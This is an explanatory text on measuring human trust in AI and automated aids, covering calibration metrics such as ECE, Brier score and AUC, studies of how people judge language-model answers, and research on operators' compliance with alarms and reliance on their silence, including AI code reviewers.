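The simplest summary is the average gap, which is the average stated probability minus the share of outputs that were correct. In the example it is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, so the operator is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average. Opposite errors cancel out in this measure. If 40 of the outputs judged at 0.6 had been right instead of 30, the average gap would be zero, even though the operator's probabilities would be 20 points too high for one group and 20 points too low for the other.

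Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by ignoring the direction of each group's error:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of judgements in group k, N is the total, pₖ is the group's average stated probability and aₖ is the share of its outputs that were correct. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10 in the original example and 0.20 in the altered version. ECE measures the size of the error but not whether people are overconfident or underconfident, so researchers need to report it with the average gap or the curve.

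The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can be calculated without grouping the judgements. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that the output is right, and o is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Each correct output judged at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. For outputs judged at 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the 100 judgements is 24.5, so the score is 0.245.

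The score also suits studies that pay people for accuracy, because operators get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an operator believes an output has probability q of being right but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q.

When everyone in a group has stated the same probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

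Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration

If a is the overall share correct, then:

- uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the system is right;
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − a)², which is larger when the groups differ more in how often the system was right;
- calibration = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − aₖ)², which is zero when every point is on the diagonal.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The groups' success rates of 0.7 and 0.6 are each 0.05 from the overall 0.65, so resolution is 0.0025. Calibration is half of 0.20², or 0.02. The score is therefore 0.2275 − 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.245.

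Someone who says 0.65 every time scores 0.2275, which is better than the first operator's score. This person has perfect calibration but no resolution, because they give every output the same probability. The first operator does distinguish between the two groups, and would have scored slightly better than this person, at 0.225, if they had said 0.7 instead of 0.9.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is a separate measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher judgement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 65 correct and 35 wrong outputs form 2,275 pairs. The operator gave the correct output the higher judgement in 700 pairs and the same judgement in 1,125, so the AUC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.55. Saying 0.65 every time would give an AUC of 0.5, the level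 of chance, and perfect discrimination would give 1. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that AUC depends only on the ranking of the judgements. The AUC would be the same if the operator had said 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.6.

Even when calibration is good, poor discrimination makes it hard to filter out errors without losing correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a language model with well-calibrated confidence that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Operators face the same trade-off when they use their own judgements to decide which outputs to discard.

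### What language models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

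The researchers extracted the model's own confidence separately and never showed it to participants. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models gave by default.

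| Model | ECE of model's confidence | ECE of people's judgements | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people and model on the first measure the calibration gap, and on the second the discrimination gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap was large and came mainly from overconfidence: participants often gave high probabilities to answers that were much less likely to be correct. On the trivia questions, the gap was only 0.024. The discrimination gap was similar for all three models. Participants were only slightly better than chance at giving correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, although the models had information that would have separated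 them much better.

Knowing the subject did not seem to help much. For the GPT-3.5 questions, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, and almost the same ECE. The study found no good evidence of a difference.

In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Long explanations, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, made people more confident than short ones, with a median of 34. Short explanations made people more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

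Stated uncertainty strongly affected people's judgements. For every model, participants gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". But the experimenters had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the judgements where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, people's ECE fell to 0.150 and their AUC rose to 0.694. The other two models showed the same pattern.

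These improvements were simulated, because no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they would on new data. But averaging over all the cut-offs they tried still gives an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649 for GPT-3.5, both better than with the default explanations.

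Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. After each multiple-choice estimate, participants chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who doubt an answer still need a way to find a better one, and these participants had little specialist knowledge.

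### Whether the gaps persist

In studies from 2026, people still struggle to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included watering a snake plant every day and multiplying force by mass to get acceleration. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, this difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55.

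Professional skill does not guarantee accurate judgement of AI output. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short AI-written checks on what a function should return. They judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of these two rates, about 0.62 here. Plain-language explanations of the checks did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

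In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics and science problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer correctly judged whether it was right 54% of the time. This rose to 60% for those who also saw arguments for and against the answer, and to the same figure for those who saw the model's full reasoning. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people in each condition and eight problems each, either improvement could be due to chance.

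People still struggle to recognise errors, so the discrimination gap has lasted at least in that sense. It is much less clear whether they still overestimate how often the best models are right, because in the studies by Warren, Kaufman and Palod and their colleagues, the answers came from older models or from the researchers themselves, and people gave ratings or verdicts instead of probabilities. Better models could turn overconfidence into underconfidence even if people's estimates stayed the same. Someone who gives every answer a 0.85 probability of being right is 30 points too high if the model is right 55% of the time, and 10 points too low if it is right 95% of the time.

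Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that models could help by stating their uncertainty accurately. Frontier models still do this poorly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. The models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more. GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Fable 5 distinguished somewhat better between its answers. A user who copied GPT-5.6-sol's ratings would be much like the person in the example who always gives the same number.

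Evidence that users can inspect may work better than a confidence figure. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that analyses event records cited the analysis steps behind its claims. Compared with no explanation, the citations raised people's estimates of the accuracy of correct statements and seemed to lower them for incorrect ones, which improves discrimination. Participants who saw citations also rated the system's overall reliability lower than those who saw its code did, perhaps because citations made errors easier to spot.

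### Confidence in the AI or in oneself

These studies measure different kinds of confidence. Kaufman and colleagues measured programmers' confidence in their own verdicts, while Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the chance that the AI is right. A programmer who is 90% sure that an AI-written check is wrong gives the AI a 10% chance of being right. Someone who confused the two measures would read the programmers' average confidence of 4 out of 5 as high trust in AI.

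Many studies instead ask people about their own final answer, produced with the AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI on 20 logical problems from the US law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about 3 points above a comparison figure for people without AI, but believed they had scored about 4 points more than they had. This overestimate of the joint result doesn't show whether they overrated the AI, their own reasoning, or their skill at deciding which of the two to follow.

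People may also have very different levels of confidence in themselves and in the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated the two separately and had more confidence in themselves in every condition, with or without a display of the model's uncertainty, though the size of the difference depended on the display. A researcher who used self-confidence as a measure of trust in the AI would have overestimated that trust and misjudged how the display affected it.

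For open-ended work, researchers may only be able to ask people how confident they are in their own answers. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a business strategy alone, with GPT-4o, or with an AI system of several specialised assistants. AI made highly educated managers more confident but did not improve their strategies. The experiment used experts' ratings of quality instead of ground truth, so it can show that confidence rose more than quality did, but not that any particular level of confidence was too high.

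### The mix of easy and hard items

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. One reason is that people's probability judgements vary less than the difficulty of the questions. A researcher can therefore change how overconfident people appear by choosing harder or easier questions.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and an operator puts its chance of being right at 85% on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones. If 80% of the tasks are easy, the AI is right 86% of the time and the operator's average judgement is 81%, so the operator looks underconfident by 5 points. If 80% are hard, the AI is right 59% of the time and the average judgement is 69%, so the same operator looks overconfident by 10 points.

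This affects how to read the results of Steyvers and colleagues, who chose questions to cover the range of model confidence roughly evenly and so included far more doubtful answers than a user would normally meet. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the 336 trivia questions they selected, but on 85% of the 5,000 they selected from. Someone whose probability judgements averaged 0.80 would overestimate its accuracy by 17 points on the selected questions and underestimate it by 5 points on the full set. The model's own AUC was also higher on the full set (0.85, compared with 0.78 on the selected questions), so people might also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones on an ordinary mix.

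Ventura and colleagues chose their cases by hand for a similar reason. Each set of 15 skin lesions included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, and cases where the system's prediction, reliability score and highlighted image areas conflicted. Choosing cases this way ensures that participants see the kinds of error the researchers care about, but the average gap then applies only to the chosen cases. If researchers know how common each kind of case is in real use, they can weight the judgements accordingly.

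Brier scores have the same problem, because the uncertainty term changes with the system's success rate. An operator who says 0.95 every time about an AI that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, far better than any score in the worked example, without knowing which outputs are wrong. Brier scores are safe to compare only when they come from the same set of outputs.

### Small groups

The worked example has only 50 outputs in each group, so its success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 70% success rate runs from about 57% to 83%. This excludes 90%, so the operator is overconfident about those outputs. But the interval for the other group's 60% success rate runs from about 46% to 74%, and a 10-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, so the operator may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones.

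ECE also overstates miscalibration in small samples, because it ignores the direction of errors and so random errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated operator who spreads 100 judgements evenly over ten groups will get an ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone, as large as the ECE in the example. With 1,000 judgements, the ECE will still be about 0.03. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE consistently showed a substantial error with 200 cases in 15 groups. They found less bias when each group contained the same number of cases than when each covered an equal range of probabilities.

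Having more people judge the same outputs doesn't solve this. In Steyvers and colleagues' first GPT-3.5 experiment, 41 participants made about 1,640 judgements, but on at most 350 questions. Extra judges make the average judgement more precise, but the success rate it is compared with is still estimated from at most 350 outcomes.

Drawing conclusions about one person is harder still. If a participant judges 40 answers, about half of them wrong, the margin of error on their AUC is roughly ±0.18. An AUC of 0.59 could therefore come from guessing or from discriminating as well as the model itself. Steyvers and colleagues could average AUC over participants, but had too little data from each to calculate individual ECEs. AUC is undefined when a person's answers are all right or all wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. For this reason, *Designing Against Deskilling*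 (2026), which compared people's confidence with the correctness of their own test answers, could calculate AUC for only about 400 of its 704 participants. Excluding everyone with a perfect score or a zero may also bias the average.

### Judgements that the question creates

Asking for a probability can change the judgement being measured. An operator who would have skimmed an answer and used it now has to evaluate it. Warren and colleagues made participants look at the conversation for at least 30 seconds before rating it. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, and Ventura and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate estimates. These steps give people a reason to try, but may also make them more careful than they would be at work.

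A curve may therefore show how well operators judge outputs when asked, which could be better than how well they judge them when deciding whether to rely on them. One way to test this is to ask for probability judgements on a random half of the outputs and record what operators do with all of them. If operators check or override more of the outputs they were asked about, asking is changing their behaviour.

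### How many scored cases a curve needs

As with trust ratings, the outcomes can arrive late, but the system has to stay the same until operators have made all the judgements for the curve. Operators' beliefs can also change as they learn, so a curve built from a year of judgements may average over different beliefs.

Clinical researchers face the same statistical problem when they test whether a model's predicted risks match what happens to patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate AUC, and at least 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *External validation of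 clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation of preferably more than 250 of each. Riley and colleagues treat the rules only as a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are spread.

For an AI system that is usually right, wrong answers are the scarce outcome, so better systems need more scored cases:

| Share of outputs correct | Scored cases for 100 wrong outputs (AUC) | Scored cases for 200 wrong outputs (curve) |
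|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| 80% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

These totals are for outputs drawn at random from normal use. Researchers can reduce them by scoring more of the outputs likely to be wrong, then correcting for that selection. Estimating ECE alone takes fewer cases. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) found that all estimation methods did badly on small samples, and that many performed about equally well above roughly 300 cases.

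The counts apply to each task type separately, because overconfidence on one type can cancel out underconfidence on another in a pooled curve. An operator who uses an AI for five types of task, and gets correct output 80% of the time on each, would need about 5,000 scored cases for five curves. Estimating only the average gap for each type would take 400 to 500 cases in total, because 80 to 100 per type are enough to measure the success rate to within about 10 points.

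## Compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence

Asking operators for probability judgements interrupts their work and may change it. Researchers who study alarms can instead record what operators do, both when an alarm sounds and when it doesn't. Joachim Meyer suggested treating these responses as two dimensions of trust in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and analysed them further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance on silence means refraining from action while no alarm sounds. (The alarm literature calls this simply "reliance".)

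An operator can show high compliance and low reliance, or the reverse. A nurse might run to every alarm from a heart monitor and still check on the patient every ten minutes in case the monitor has missed something. A single trust rating would not show the difference between the two.

### What an alarm and a silence tell the operator

In signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people or machines detect events, each case has one of four outcomes. When an event occurs, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When no event occurs, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that do. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain an event.

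Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases contain a real event, and that an aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Silence | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 900 cases, or 90%. But an operator who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are real, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). Here it is 18/116, or 16%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences without an event, here 882/884, or 99.8%. An operator who applies the 90% figure to both alarms and silences will overestimate the PPV by more than 70 percentage points and underestimate the NPV by about 10. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because an aid that never sounded would be right in 98% of these cases.

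With a hit rate h, a false alarm rate f and a base rate b, the general formulas are:

PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − b) / ((1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b)

When b is small, non-events are so common that false alarms can easily outnumber hits. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low PPV. Designers usually choose lenient thresholds because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites evidence that well over half the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

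### When to answer an alarm

Whether a 16% chance of a real event justifies a response depends on what the mistakes cost. Let c_f be the cost of a needless response and c_m the cost of a miss, and let p be the probability that there is a real event. Responding costs (1 − p)c_f on average, and doing nothing costs p × c_m. Responding is therefore cheaper when p × c_m is greater than (1 − p)c_f, which rearranges to:

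p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

After an alarm, p is the PPV. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless response, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the operator should answer every alarm. If a miss costs 3 times as much, the threshold is 25% and the operator should answer none. The table gives the total cost of three policies for the 116 alarms, counting each needless response as 1.

| Alarms answered | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 3 |
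|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 98 |
| 16%, picked at random | 319 | 61 |
| None | 360 | 54 |

Answering 16% of the alarms because 16% are real is not the best policy at either cost ratio. An operator's compliance rate therefore should not equal the alarm's accuracy, at least when the operator has no other information.

The same rule applies to silence, where p is 1 − NPV, or 2/884. Acting on every silent case is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 441 times as harmful as a needless response. For alarms, the threshold is about 5.4 times. If the ratio of harms is between those two thresholds, this operator should respond to every alarm and not act on silent cases, even though five out of six alarms are false.

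The calculation changes if the operator can check alarms against the raw data. Suppose a check takes almost no effort and always reveals the truth. The operator then checks every alarm and acts on only the 18 real ones, for a compliance rate of 16%. An operator who acts on 18 alarms picked at random has the same rate, but if missing a real alarm is 20 times as bad as acting on a false one, the result is nearly as bad as ignoring every alarm. To tell the two operators apart, a researcher has to know which alarms were real.

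### The two rates in baggage screening

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, calculated both rates for people searching X-ray images for guns and knives:

compliance rate = alarms after which the operator reported a target / all alarms

reliance rate = "no target" messages after which the operator cleared the bag / all "no target" messages

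The main test had 265 images, half of which contained a target. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students took part, and about half of each group had an aid that was 75% reliable. The aid always signaled when a target was present, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object. Participants knew only that it could sometimes fail.

The screeners had a compliance rate of 76% and a reliance rate of 96%, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that the screeners' rates nearly match the aid's reliability, which they put at 75% for alarms and 100% for silence. They suggest that experience helps screeners estimate how well such an aid performs.

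The comparison makes sense for silence, because every bag the aid cleared was free of guns and knives, so the ideal reliance rate was 100%. For alarms, a compliance rate that matches the 75% proves little. A screener who ignored the aid and recognised every weapon by eye would also confirm the true alarms and reject the false ones. These screeners may have done something close to that, because they detected targets about equally well with and without the aid, while the students did better with it.

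Chavaillaz and colleagues also gave participants the Jian trust questionnaire. Screeners and students rated the aid similarly, despite their different behaviour. Among students, those with higher trust ratings complied more (a correlation of 0.56), but trust had no relation to reliance on silence (0.00). Among screeners, trust had no relation to compliance or reliance. These correlations come from 15 students and 12 screeners, so the study could reliably detect only very strong relations.

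A better measure of compliance takes account of what operators would have done without the aid. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had people do some of the task unaided and calculated how ready they were to report a target:

C = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

C is calculated from the operator's own rates of reporting targets and non-targets, which z converts into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. A lower C means a greater readiness to report a target. Compliance is the unaided C minus the C after an alarm. Reliance on silence is the C after a "no target" message minus the unaided C. For example, someone who reports 70% of targets and 30% of non-targets without help has a C of 0. If they report 90% of targets and 60% of non-targets after an alarm, C falls to −0.77, so compliance is 0.77. A compliance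 of zero means that the alarm did not change the person's readiness to report a target, however often they agreed with it.

### Crying wolf and matching

Operators who experience many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this effect in 138 students who did a demanding manual task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

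Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching. It is usually a mistake, just as accepting a random 80% of an AI's answers does worse than accepting them all. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If one kind of error is worse, answering no alarms may be better than answering all of them, but random matching still can't beat the better of those two policies.

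People don't seem to choose matching after careful thought. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found it in choices with money at stake, even where there was no pattern to discover. Many of the people who matched rated always choosing the likelier option as the better strategy once they heard it described. Bliss and colleagues' students had apparently learned roughly how accurate the alarms were, so their beliefs were well calibrated, but matching their responses to that accuracy was a poor strategy. A researcher who took equality between compliance and accuracy as the ideal would have rated them highly.

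People also continue to respond somewhat to bad alarms even when doing so is useless. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students sorting items in a simulated production task partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end.

*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) reports that, in earlier studies, operators who could look at the raw data checked most alarms from a system with a low PPV instead of ignoring them. False alarms then mainly waste operators' time, which a compliance rate that records only the final action does not measure.

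### Whether false alarms also undermine silence

In Meyer's analysis, false alarms would affect only an ideal operator's compliance, and misses only their reliance on silence, because the PPV applies only to alarms and the NPV only to silence. Experimenters have tested whether real operators keep the two behaviours separate by lowering one predictive value and checking whether the behaviour tied to the other value changes.

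*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, describes an experiment in which 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge and working out in their heads whether its reading had left a permitted range. There were 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and half included a failure on the gauge. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

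Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid took to notice a failure (0.91 seconds).

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance on silence by how well students tracked a target with a joystick before any alarm or failure. Students who relied on silence could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. The average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, against about 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The two imperfect aids did not differ significantly, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked clearly worse than those with the perfect one. Yet they had no reason to check the gauge while their aid was silent, because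 it had never missed a failure.

There may be another reason they looked. Their aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they might have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because preparation should have made responses faster, but responses were slower. That is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

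The experiment also shows why compliance needs to be measured separately for true and false alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, for an overall compliance rate of about 67%. That is above the aid's PPV of 56% and might look like mild overreliance, but the overall rate hides the fact that students were fairly good at telling true alarms from false ones.

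In Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid whose reliability ranged from 55% to 100%. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance on silence a little, while misses reduced reliance on silence a lot and compliance a little. Rice and Hunt's *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) compared four models in a similar target-search experiment and concluded that only a model with several processes could explain the behaviour.

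These experiments included aids that made only one type of error, or none, which may have made the difference between alarms and silence unusually obvious. In the 2012 experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, every aid made both types of error. Sixty students saw a red or green cue, decided whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3, and received feedback on every trial. Two groups had aids with a PPV of 75% or 95% and an NPV of 90%, and the other two had aids with an NPV of 75% or 95% and a PPV of 90%. The NPV had no detectable effect on compliance. But when the PPV was 75%, reliance on silence disappeared. Students given a green cue were then no less ready to report a target than students without a cue.

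Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people trust a "no target" cue only if they think the system would have detected a target. That doesn't fit their results very well, because the students stopped relying on the silence of the aid that missed slightly fewer targets. From the signal detection values they report, that aid, which had a 75% PPV, detected about 92% of targets, while the aid with the 95% PPV detected about 90%. A general drop in trust isn't a full explanation either, because lowering the NPV reduced the aid's overall accuracy by just as much, yet compliance didn't fall. But with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on compliance.

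Students in this study gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so the response threshold was 50%. Every cue was right at least 75% of the time, so it was worth following for anyone who couldn't see more in the image. The students would have separated targets from non-targets better by following the cues and ignoring the images. This is clear evidence of underreliance, which the researchers could detect only because they had set both the predictive values and the payoffs.

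### One kind of trust or two

Even if false alarms and misses change different behaviours, operators may not have one kind of trust for alarms and another for silence. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether trust is involved at all. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. False alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance on silence, as they would for an ideal operator.

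Participants also rated their trust. Chancey and Handley used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Part of the effect of false alarms on compliance passed through trust. The evidence favoured no such role for trust in the effect of misses on reliance on silence. They conclude that compliance and reliance on silence do not reflect two types of trust. Their explanation is that trust matters when operators face a noticeable choice and some risk, and an alarm requires a choice in a way that silence does not.

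In the high-risk group, some factors of trust linked false alarms to reliance on silence, even though the overall effect was absent. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), describes a chain of effects that starts with participants' view of the system's performance and runs through other grounds for trust, but reports no such chain for misses. Mediation analysis can't establish that trust caused the behaviour, because the experimenters varied the errors but only measured trust. Chancey's earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2013), warned that other variables might predict responses better and advised caution about defining trust as a type of behaviour.

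| Study | False alarms and compliance | False alarms and reliance on silence | Misses and compliance | Misses and reliance on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Lower | Lower | No clear effect | Lower |
| Rice | Much lower | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Not compared | Lower | No clear effect | Not compared |
| Chancey and Handley | Lower | No effect | No effect | Lower |

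Researchers disagree mainly about whether false alarms reduce reliance on silence, and some of the disagreement may come from how their experiments produced the false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with a cockpit alert for nearby traffic. With a lower alert threshold, the pilots complied less but controlled the aircraft better, which suggests that they relied more on silence. The lower threshold added false alarms but also reduced misses. Their event counts give a PPV that fell only from 78% to 72% and an NPV that rose from 71% to 82%. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56% and the comparison aid was perfect. A designer who moves the threshold of an existing detector is making a change more like Wickens and Colcombe's.

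Perceived risk also seems to affect how often people check an aid's output. Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students give up 2 points to look again at an image before answering, with 10 points at stake on each answer. Some believed they were using an alarm system for cancer screening, while others thought they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. When the aid was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer condition often rechecked after both alarms and silences, while those in the tissue condition rechecked much less after either. Across the aids, students also rechecked silences more often than alarms, even when the PPV and NPV were both 80%.

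The points were the same in both conditions, so the best policy for earning them was too. Students who thought about cancer may have added a penalty for misses that wasn't in the payoffs. This is a problem for the cost threshold as a standard, because a researcher who uses the official payoffs may classify someone as distrustful who only takes misses more seriously. It could also help explain why reliance on silence is fragile, because a missed event is often the outcome operators fear most.

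None of the proposed explanations fits all the results. But every study that tested the link found that false alarms reduce compliance, and only one found that misses affect it. Compliance rates therefore can't be used to measure reliance, or vice versa. An operator who answers every alarm may or may not also be watching when there is no alarm.

### AI reviewers and agents that raise flags

The distinction between compliance and reliance applies to AI systems that flag some problems and leave the rest unmarked. For example, an AI code reviewer comments on only some lines of a proposed change, and an agent working on a long task only sometimes stops to ask a question. Each comment or question is a kind of alarm, and the absence of one is a silence. A chatbot that always answers has no comparable silence, so trust in it has to be measured differently.

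Compliance with AI code reviewers appears to be low. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers accepted 36.4% of reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial tool, by changing the code or opening a ticket for later. They rejected 56.3%, and the remaining 7.3% started a discussion. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) counted only comments it classed as valid. Developers changed the code after 60% of comments by human reviewers, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

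A low compliance rate is hard to interpret without predictive values and costs. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects as invalid, so part of the low compliance may be a sensible response to false alarms. But if the developers' verdicts also serve as ground truth, they can never wrongly reject a comment, which rules out underreliance by definition. The 2025 study comes closer to measuring disuse because it includes only valid comments. Even a valid comment can be about something too minor to be worth a change, in which case c_m in the cost rule is small.

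Experience reduced compliance in code review but increased it in baggage screening. The least experienced developers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced, while certified screeners complied more than students. Perhaps experienced developers see more reasons to leave code as it is, and experienced screeners recognise the knives that the aid has marked. Compliance depends on what operators can see for themselves as well as on what they think of the aid.

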